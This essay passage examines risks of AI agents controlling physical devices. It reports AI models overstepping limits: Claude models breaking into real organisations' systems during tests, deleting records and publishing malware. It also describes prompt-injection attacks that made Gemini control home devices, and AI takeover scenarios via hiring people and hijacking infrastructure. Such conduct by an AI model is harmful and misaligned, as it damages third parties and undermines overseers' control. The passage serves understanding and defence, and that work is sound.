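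The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios in all, using invitations, emails and shared documents. In some, Gemini deleted calendar events, revealed the contents of emails, disclosed the user's location or started a video call that showed the user. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, but they used the same Gemini products as the public. The attacks required no special hardware or knowledge of how Gemini worked internally.

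Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They adapted a method from the car industry that combines the worst effect of each threat with its likelihood. To estimate likelihood, they scored each threat from 0 to 3 on six factors, such as equipment and expertise, and averaged the scores. The 73% figure is not the share of attacks that succeed or of users who are in danger.

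Take the boiler. Suppose the attack needs only a laptop (3), hardly any expertise (3) and less than a day of preparation (3), and can happen at any time (3). Suppose also that the attacker has to know the victim's email address (2) and that an everyday question sets it off (2). The average is

(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7,

which counts as "very likely" because it is above 2.4. The method treats switching on a boiler as a moderate effect, so the overall risk is high. Opening a window is a severe effect, because a burglar could climb in, and its risk would be very high. But turning off the lights is a moderate effect too, so a very easy way of doing that also earns a high rating. The 73% therefore says as much about how easy the attacks were as about how much harm they could do.

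The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By June, Google said it had added more confirmation prompts before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such measures would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google thanked them but called their techniques "theoretical", although they had recorded the attacks on video.

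Google tested the fixes itself. A classifier alone would not be enough, because invitations cost nothing to send. If it caught 99% of planted messages and an attacker sent one to each of 100 people, the chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

### Why a secure device still obeys

The boiler in this attack worked as designed when it accepted the command, which came from the owner's assistant through the owner's account. Replacing a factory password or installing the latest software would not have stopped the attack. Matter's certificates would not have stopped it either, because the command came through an approved controller.

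An attacker who breaks into a device usually has to find a flaw in that product, and may have to find another flaw to attack a different brand. But an attacker who deceives an AI assistant can gain access to devices of every brand the owner has connected to it. The assistant also has access to information that household devices such as boilers don't hold, including the owner's calendar, which may show when the house will be empty.

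The attacker is also limited to what the assistant can do. If the platform does not let any agent unlock a door, as is the case with Google's Home MCP, no invitation can make the assistant unlock one. An assistant in the cloud is also easier to repair than a device, because Google could protect all Gemini users through changes on its own servers.

### Agents that can write to equipment

Since those attacks, agents have gained more ways to reach devices, including Home MCP. Many of these agents also read web pages and email, where strangers can plant instructions. Such an instruction could create an automation that keeps causing trouble long after the conversation ends.

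Prompt injection still worked on some agents in 2026. In September, a researcher hijacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by asking it to summarise a page, according to The Next Web. That attack did not involve household devices, but an agent that reads a page before changing a thermostat faces the same risk.

Industrial companies are also giving AI access to equipment. In the SANS survey, 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production or process control. Of the systems already in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents did not know whether the system could do this.

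Even if all of the 37% were past the pilot stage, and each had one system, only about

0.37 × 0.26 ≈ 10%

of the organisations would knowingly have AI with that kind of access. The uncertain cases could double the number. Respondents may not know because several companies supply different parts of the system: one the AI, another the cloud service and a third the controllers. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, found that no single company documents whether the combination can send commands.

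An attacker who took over such a connection by planting text or stealing a password could set a temperature too high for the equipment or change it too fast for the process. Hoffman recommends placing checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits, restrict how fast a value can change, and flag anything unusual. A person would have to approve changes that affect safety.

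These checks do not depend on recognising planted text, so they would still work if the attacker found a wording that no classifier had seen. They would also catch an ordinary mistake by the model. But they can't stop every harmful command, because many are within the normal limits. For example, people often open a window on a warm afternoon, but the same command is dangerous when the family is away for a week.

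## Would an AI system acting against its operators need connected devices?

People chose the targets in all the attacks described so far, even when an AI model did much of the technical work. An AI system that pursued aims its operators did not want would be a different case. If networked equipment would add a great deal to such a system's power, keeping AI systems away from pumps, cars and robots would limit what it could do. But the precaution would do little more than protect the equipment if the system could get the same results by hiring people.

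### Direct effects and dependence

Connected devices could matter because they let software act directly on the physical world, and because disconnecting them becomes disruptive once people depend on them. When an interviewer asked the philosopher Nick Bostrom whether people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, he replied, "Where is the off-switch to the entire Internet?" (*Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, 2014). People would struggle to turn off the internet even though it has no plans of its own. In a later talk, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, he said that shutting a system down is hard once people have "grown dependent" on it.

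Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think such an AI would start by paying or blackmailing people, gain leverage over many more by hacking critical infrastructure, and eventually acquire a physical presence through machinery and robots. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI might not need to hack robots, because AI companies might put their models in charge of fleets of them. They also argue that the longer AI takes to become that capable, the more robots there will be to take over.

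None of these writers thinks connected devices are essential. Bostrom said in the same interview that the danger lies in a machine's mind rather than its body, and that a superintelligence with no physical reach might manipulate people into giving it some. Yudkowsky and Soares think a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises a long story from their book about an AI called Sable. In the summary, which mentions no hijacked cars or thermostats, Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic factories.

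### Hiring, persuading and deceiving people

Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest case that an AI system could act against its operators without connected devices. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AI systems about as capable as people are working together to overthrow humanity. He considers only whether they could win, not why they would try.

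His argument relies on numbers. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers used for training could then provide

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The inputs are rough guesses about an AI built around 2036. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be 30 million of them, more than ten times the membership of the US armed forces and reserves.

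Karnofsky argues that these copies could earn money by trading or inventing things and use it to recruit people. Their human allies would rent servers and buy property, so the authorities would see only ordinary human owners. He expects companies to give AI systems control of many robots anyway, and perhaps of weapons, but he doesn't think the AI would need them. If people instead kept advanced AI scarce, he thinks the danger could be greater in some ways, because a single escaped system would find plenty of computers to copy itself onto and few other AI systems competing for them.

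An AI account has already attracted a lot of money. AI Frontiers reports that Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for funds to hire a server. If it could spend all of that on labour at $25 an hour, it could buy

$50 million ÷ $25 = 2 million hours,

or about a year's work from 1,000 people. A thousand people with vans and tools could do far more than a thousand hijacked smart locks. But a person, Andy Ayrey, created and supervised the account, so the case shows that people will send money to an AI, not that an AI can spend it unsupervised.

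Yudkowsky tested persuasion in 2002 by playing an AI that had to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. At least two gatekeepers released it within two hours, according to The Spectator, although he had nothing of value to offer them. He never published the conversations, and the gatekeepers risked nothing by giving in, so this is weak evidence about what people would do in a real emergency.

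### Why the physical world might slow AI down

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable but deny that it must also become more powerful, because people decide what to connect to it.

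They give several reasons why the physical world limits AI. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a car cannot learn by crashing millions of times on real streets. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten. For example, an experienced operator may know that one valve sticks in cold weather. An AI system may have to learn such things separately at each site.

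Organisations also extend trust gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of something important. An AI could behave well until it had that control, and they acknowledge that models already show some deceptive behaviour. They treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power do and should lie outside the system.

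Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours travelling on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, so the whole trip is only

3 ÷ (0.2 + 1) = 2.5 times as fast.

They concede that physical delays limit a fast-thinking AI in the same way, but argue that the delays matter less than people expect. Such an AI could learn more from existing data, run many tests at once or build equipment that tests faster. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early with the help of better methods and equipment.

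That reply is stronger for biology than for a particular factory. Existing measurements might contain the answer to a general question about chemistry, but they won't show that a valve sticks if nobody recorded it. An intruder who needed to control thousands of different sites would have to learn such facts at each one. An AI that needed only a laboratory and a few assistants would avoid most of that work.

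Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Karnofsky's argument about human helpers is weaker. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount an earlier test in which a model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly and the test is weak evidence about persuading them to do something dangerous. But a hostile AI may not need that kind of persuasion. A courier who takes $200 to deliver a box is not acting against his own interests. An AI with money could hire many people for ordinary jobs without telling any of them the purpose.

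Their essay also excludes military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis. Karnofsky's scenario includes AI systems that already operate drones and other weapons, and armies may not wait for the years of testing that delay the civilian use of self-driving cars.

### How many devices could do something consequential?

Of the roughly 21 billion connected devices, most only measure something or do a small household job. A rough count of the more powerful ones might start with the 400 million connected cars outside China and the 0.7 billion wired hubs, which include industrial controllers. Together they make up

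1.1 ÷ 21 ≈ 5%

of the total. This leaves out China's cars, but it includes ordinary routers, and most cars' outside connections cannot steer them.

Few industrial controllers are easy to reach. Censys found about 5,200 Rockwell controllers exposed to the internet. Even if ten times as many from other makers were exposed, an AI could reach fewer than 60,000 this way, scattered among sites with different equipment. To reach the rest, it would have to break into one network at a time.

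Manufacturers' systems are a bigger worry. General Motors has more than 16 million connected vehicles, and the flaw in Subaru's staff website gave access to its connected cars in three countries. An AI that took over one such system would not have to break into each car separately. The number of companies that can send commands or software updates to millions of machines therefore matters more than the number of machines.

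Most of these machines would be more useful for causing damage than for building anything. An AI that could stop a million cars would have a powerful threat, but it could not use those cars to make computer chips. Researchers still dispute whether hijacked appliances could black out a large power grid, and an AI that succeeded would endanger its own electricity supply. Data centres have backup generators, but these usually depend on fuel delivered by road.

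### How long control lasts after people notice

Takeovers of physical equipment have usually been short. The Muleshoe tank overflowed for at least half an hour, and Ukraine's 2015 blackout lasted up to six hours. The operators near Aliquippa switched to manual control.

These attackers were people with limited resources. An AI with millions of copies could strike many sites at once, and repair crews would then be the limit. If 100 pumping stations each needed a two-hour visit and a region had five crews, restoring them all would take

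100 × 2 ÷ 5 = 40 hours,

not counting travel. With 10,000 stations and the same crews, it would take 4,000 hours, or more than five months of work around the clock. Utilities would presumably borrow staff from elsewhere, but they could not do that if every region had the same problem.

Control of a hijacked device lasts longer when nobody notices it, as with Stuxnet. But a hijacked pump that keeps running normally only gives an AI the option of misusing it later. Secret control of servers is more useful. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that appear to be doing a company's work while using its computers for their own plans. The company would keep paying for the electricity, and no physical damage would alert anyone.

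### Would robots replace human hands?

An AI that depends on people for repairs cannot easily operate without them. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. One reader replied that this would soon change, and suggested considering a ban on such robots so that computers would continue to depend on people.

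Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson expect that with AI-controlled robots and drones, the supply and cost of human labour will no longer limit what people can build. The same machines could remove those limits for an AI working against people. But there are still few robots. By the usual estimates, factories have about five million, or roughly one for every thousand working-age people, and many are arms bolted to the floor.

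Yudkowsky and Soares think software limits today's robots more than hardware does. Recent tests give them some support, since the best AI system in W2W-Bench built only half of its LEGO structures correctly even though the simulator supplied two working robot arms. If software is the main obstacle, an update could make existing robots much more useful. But an update would not enable a fixed arm to walk or climb an electricity pylon. Somebody would also have to build many more robots, which for now requires factories with many human workers.

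This matters most in scenarios where AI systems eliminate humanity. An AI system pursuing only money or political influence could leave the repairs to people, who would have their own reasons to keep the power on.

### What it costs to unplug

How disruptive it is to unplug an AI system depends on what the system is connected to. *Un-unpluggability* makes this point by treating resistance to shutdown as a relation between a system and its surroundings. Switching off the assistant that runs a bedroom air conditioner causes almost no disruption, because the owner still has a remote control. Google's data centres can return to their older cooling rules. Switching off the AI that controls the distillation column at ENEOS Materials would be more disruptive, since the experienced operators are retiring and each year without practice makes manual control harder for the rest.

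California banned Waymo's cars from freeways six days after they entered a construction closure, which shows that authorities can disconnect a system that many people use. But passengers could still ride in Waymo's cars on city streets or call a taxi with a driver. A government would find it harder to remove cars like these if most people had given up driving.

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies will hesitate to shut down an AI that earns them revenue. They also expect a capable AI to hide its intentions until copies are running elsewhere, when turning off the original would achieve little. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4o as a mild example of users' attachment to an AI. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI was under commercial pressure but had not lost control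 of the model, since it could still have refused.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that dependence on one system would be dangerous. They describe an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and, by misbehaving, destroys data on a huge scale. They propose avoiding such concentration of power, which would also make it less disruptive to unplug any single system. Kraus suggests that billions of other capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some of them could help people resist it if it were hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could keep those agents on their side.

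Dependence can grow without any AI seeking it. A plant saves money when it retires its last manual operator, and it has little reason to consider how hard it would be for the whole country to switch back to manual operation at once.

### What Claude did on the real internet

These arguments mostly concern what a hostile AI could do. There is much less evidence about what models try to do, and the best of it comes from accidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January.

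Each test asked Claude to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The four incidents involved different models:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
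| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Mythos 5 was the most persistent. To publish its software on PyPI, the main public library of Python programs, it needed an email address, and to register one it needed a phone number. According to Anthropic, the model looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. The phone check, one of the outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, delayed the model but did not stop it.

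Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and called the behaviour misaligned, having found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

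Anthropic found no attempt to conceal these actions, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It was assessing its own products, but has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records for a separate investigation. The findings also do not cover an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

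The break-ins were rare. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. But the low rate is not very reassuring, because it is probably due more to how seldom a test had this particular fault than to the models' restraint. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

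McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that an OpenAI agent escaped its enclosed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

Anthropic's account describes no model seeking control of physical equipment. The models targeted databases, accounts and passwords because they were looking for a hidden piece of information. Booz Allen's model did move a robot arm, but the testers had set its objectives. These incidents are therefore poor evidence that current models would try to seize machinery to resist their operators.

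A more ordinary danger is that an AI system could damage equipment while following its instructions. Engineers often test control software on a simulated plant before connecting it to the real one. If someone connected a model to the real plant by mistake, and the model dismissed the signs that the pumps were real, it could carry out the test as asked and damage them.

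## What stops a wrong command, and can people still take over?

If a model mistakes a real pump for a simulated one and sends it a harmful command, several safeguards usually have to fail before anyone gets hurt. Engineers call these safeguards barriers. Some are part of the machine and contain no software, some block the command before it reaches the machine, and others depend on a person noticing the problem.

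### Barriers at the machine

The simplest barrier is a physical limit. A hot-water tank normally has a spring-loaded relief valve. If the pressure rises too far, the water pushes the valve open, whatever temperature the controller is set to. A thermal fuse melts and cuts the current when a heater gets too hot. Neither part has a network connection, so nobody can disable it remotely. A cheap temperature switch on the defrost heaters might have protected some of the hacked French freezers.

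An independent safety system is separate equipment that forces a process into a safe state whatever the normal controller does. In a chemical plant, it typically has its own sensor, controller and valve. Suppose the normal controller keeps the liquid in a tank between 2 and 4 metres deep, and the safety system closes a second inlet valve at 4.5 metres. An attacker who changes the normal controller's target to 6 metres will stop production but won't flood the site.

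The separate unit that prevented conflicting greens at the Michigan junctions was a similar device, called a conflict monitor. Every junction with signals has one, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from a regional planning council in Kansas City. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so a false report from the controller doesn't affect it. In Texas, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red in every direction after a malfunction, so all drivers have to stop before crossing. Voltage measurements would miss a problem mentioned in Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*, where strong winds or a collision turn a signal so that the wrong drivers see its green light.

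### Three barriers and one intruder

Suppose a plant has three barriers, and each fails once in every 10 emergencies. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 50 chance that an intruder has disabled all three at once, perhaps because they share a network and a password. The combined risk is

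0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021,

or about 1 in 48, which is 21 times higher. Improving the three barriers would hardly help. Even if each failed only once in 100 emergencies, the combined risk would still be about 1 in 50. Adding a relief valve that the intruder can't reach would help much more. If the valve also failed once in 10 emergencies, the combined risk would drop to about 1 in 480.

The calculation treats the emergency as bad luck, but an intruder who has disabled the barriers can then cause one deliberately.

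A failure rate of 1 in 10 is plausible for a neglected barrier. A safety device does nothing most of the time, so it can break without anyone noticing. If it breaks λ times a year on average and engineers test it every T years, the chance of finding it broken in an emergency is roughly λT ÷ 2. For a device that breaks about once in 10 years, that gives

- tested every two years: 0.1 × 2 ÷ 2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10
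- tested every month: 0.1 × (1 ÷ 12) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.004, or 1 in 240.

### Triton

In 2017 attackers installed malware called Triton on a refinery's safety system. Threatpost, citing E&E News, identifies the site as Petro Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. An indictment described in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that Evgeny Gladkikh, who worked for a Russian defence ministry institute, took part in the attack. Prosecutors say the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. They could then have damaged the refinery and injured people nearby.

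Triton caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Threatpost reports that the engineers working that weekend were unaware as the shutdown systems activated.

The safety controller had three processors that checked one another's work, and investigators traced the shutdown to a failed check between them. Using three processors protects a plant when one breaks, but it offers much less protection against someone who can load the same malicious program onto all three. The refinery escaped harm because its equipment shut down after an internal error and because the attackers made a mistake. Without the mistake, they might have kept control of the safety system unnoticed.

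The refinery had also weakened its own protection. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the safety controller's key switch was in program mode, which allows changes, and that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against standard practice. An intruder on that network could therefore try to attack both the normal controls and the safety system meant to work if they failed.

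### Keys, separate networks and permissions

A key switch on a controller blocks remote reprogramming because someone has to turn it by hand. After the 2026 attacks on American water systems, the FBI advised utilities to leave the switch in the "run" position except when updating the controller. It told them to check the program before turning the key to "run", because doing so could lock in an intruder's changes. After the Triton attack on a safety controller, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators of that type of controller to remove the key and set up an alarm for whenever the switch was in program mode.

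Keys are cheap but inconvenient. A contractor who looks after 50 pumping stations will want to update them from the office, and so may leave every switch in the remote position. Some controllers have only a software switch, which is presumably easier for an intruder to change. A key also can't protect set points, because operators need to adjust them while the plant is running.

The strictest form of segmentation uses a one-way link that lets sensor readings out of the plant but no commands in. An AI system on the other side can warn that a pump is vibrating strangely, but it can't start the pump. If the operators want AI to send commands too, the plant needs a two-way connection, and the computer that handles it becomes an attractive target, like the gateway in Booz Allen's test factory.

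For AI agents in the home, the most dependable barrier is narrow permissions, such as Google's block on unlocking doors. Confirmation prompts are weaker, especially when they appear often. If a household gives its agent 40 commands a day, each command takes three tool calls, and the owner has to approve every call, the owner will see 120 prompts a day. If one in 5,000 is harmful, a harmful one will appear about every six weeks, after thousands of harmless ones, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

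People often ignore such requests even when there are fewer of them. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to an Android app's permissions when installing it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts. That figure shows that prompts rarely stop an action, but not that users approved carelessly, since most of the requests were probably fine. An agent that asked only before unusual or irreversible actions would give its owner more reason to read each prompt.

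Logs help people trace and reverse a wrong command, though they can't stop it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American agency published with Australia's cyber agency and seven other bodies, recommends logging an AI system's actions under an identity it shares with no person or other machine. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell whether an operator or the AI changed a set point. The log should also include the old value so that someone can restore it, and a copy should be stored where an intruder can't delete it.

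### How well people watch machines

Many plans for safe automation rely on a person who watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. People are bad at this when failures are rare. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the jumps.

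The same weakness contributed to a death in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software did not correctly predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, so the driver was the main remaining safeguard.

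Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. That is 250 times the rate of one every ten minutes given as manageable in a widely used industry guideline. AI could make this worse. If a plant used AI to monitor 2,000 sensors, and each produced just one false alarm a month, operators would get a false alarm about every 22 minutes. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

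People also lose skills they don't use, though not all at the same rate. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures without the automation. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Neither study involved industrial operators, but a plant where AI makes most adjustments could face the same problem.

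Some events happen too fast for even an alert person to stop. Help Net Security says the 16-minute break-in at Booz Allen's test factory would leave human defenders almost no time to intervene. An operator who lives half an hour from a pumping station would arrive too late to stop an attack that fast. Faults in motors and electrical circuits can do damage in well under a second.

Engineers can reply that a well-designed limit doesn't need constant attention. A traffic signal's conflict monitor works as well at four in the morning as at noon, however many false alarms there have been that day. The argument is strong when engineers can specify the danger in advance, such as conflicting green lights or a tank level above 4.5 metres. It is weaker when the danger depends on circumstances, as with a window that opens while the family is away.

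People also have to choose the limits, test the devices and put the key back in the right position. They are probably more useful doing these jobs, and approving a few important changes, than watching a screen all day. But CISA and its partners argue that involving operators in routine decisions helps to maintain the training they will need in an emergency.

### Running equipment by hand

When the barriers fail, the last resort is to operate the equipment without its usual controls. The FBI found that the effect of the 2026 attacks on each water utility depended partly on whether the utility could switch to manual operation. It advised operators to practise this and to routinely test their backups and standby equipment.

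Manual operation takes a lot of work. Suppose a utility has 20 pumping stations and someone has to visit each one every four hours, with half an hour per visit including travel. That would take

20 × 6 × 0.5 = 60 hours of work a day,

compared with 24 for one person at a SCADA screen around the clock. A utility that has reduced its staff because of automation may manage this for a day or two but not for a month. The stations also need gauges that people can read on site and valves that they can turn by hand. If a plant replaces its last handwheel with a motor, no amount of training will let its staff close that valve during a power cut.

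### The night the smart beds got stuck

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud computing provider, had a major outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that involved no attacker. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the outage began with software that keeps a list of internet addresses for a database that many other services use.

AWS ran three copies of the program that updates this list, in separate zones, to protect against the loss of one zone. AWS describes the copies as fully independent, but they shared a flaw. One copy ran unusually slowly and applied an old list over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address and the system in a state that none of the copies could repair. Engineers had to fix the record by hand.

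The slow copy had checked that its list was the newest before it started, but the list was out of date by the time the copy applied it. A person's approval can also go out of date. An owner may tell an agent at six o'clock that it can close the garage door, and a child may be standing underneath by the time the agent closes it.

AWS's automatic protections then made the disruption worse. A system that detects broken equipment began removing healthy equipment from service, and engineers had to switch off part of that system. AWS fixed the address list within three hours, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half.

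During an Amazon cloud outage, customers reported that their Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Some owners of Eight Sleep beds, which heat, cool and tilt, could not change their settings. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes a user who said one side of the bed had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not turn down. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that one woman unplugged her bed.

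The day after the outage began, Eight Sleep started releasing an "outage mode" that lets the phone app control the bed over Bluetooth. The company could have included this from the start, since the phone and the bed are normally in the same room. People could still have adjusted an air conditioner with its own buttons during the outage.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but the requests piled up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

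*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports, using figures from Waymo, that 829 cars stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually moved on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and were on hold for most of that time.

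The SFMTA was asking for stricter rules, and it admits that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's. But the evidence of the delayed ambulance and the hotline calls comes from the city's own records, and Waymo has apologised for the disruption.

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour there are 600 cars waiting, and the next car to ask will wait

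600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes.

Stalled robotaxis block others, which may then need help too. Stanford CIS, a university centre that studies technology and law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that certain cars might have to be moved first to clear the rest. Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how many cars it has for each remote worker, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

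Waymo responded partly by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and rely less on people. This should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution. The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of cars could stop in the streets during an earthquake or fire if they lose contact with remote staff.

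### When it is safe to stop

Stopping a machine is safe only if it stops in a safe place and nobody depends on it. Gioino (2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Some passengers could have opened the doors but were afraid to get out in the middle lane of a ring road, according to The Republic. Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure, but videos appeared to show that other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

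The safest response to a failure therefore depends on the equipment:

| Equipment | Safer response when control fails | Danger of simply switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Heated bed | Turn off the heat | A cold night |
| Closing garage door | Stop or reverse | A house left open |
| Road junction | Flash red in every direction | Drivers who don't see the dark signal |
| Robotaxi | Leave the traffic lane, then park | Blocked ambulances and rear-end collisions |
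| Shop freezer | Keep cooling to the last safe target | Spoiled food |
| Pump supplying a town | Run between fixed local limits | Lost water pressure |

Engineers can build some of these responses into the hardware. A spring can close a fuel valve or open a cooling-water valve when the power fails. This is harder for a robotaxi, which has to keep sensing the road and steering until it reaches a safe place to park.

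### Guidance on AI in industrial plants

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partners from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance that addressed many of these problems. They expect operators to use conventional machine learning mostly near the equipment, for jobs such as spotting faults, and large language models mostly on business networks. Because language models are unreliable and sometimes invent information, the agencies say they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

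They advise operators to consider first whether an established tool would do the job, then to test any AI away from the working plant. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They say suppliers should disclose the AI in their products and let customers switch it off. Where possible, they recommend that the plant send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent inbound access.

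Google's data-centre cooling already follows some of this advice, since conventional controls check each instruction and can take over. The AI that moves the valves at ENEOS Materials seems to follow it less closely, because the published evidence includes no sign of a fallback. But requiring a person to approve each change would have removed much of the benefit of automating a job that operators used to do by hand.

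The agencies leave the hardest decisions to operators. They recommend setting an error threshold at which the plant stops using the AI, but don't say what it should be. They also don't say how many systems one person can supervise, how quickly that person must be able to respond or how often staff should practise manual control. In their fictional example of an AI that predicts generator failures, they say false alarms have to be "rare" but don't give a number.

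This is partly because each industry has different equipment and dangers. The agencies also acknowledge that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment, and that tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be good enough for OT. The guidance is voluntary and does not change any operator's legal duties.

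## What does the law require of makers and operators?

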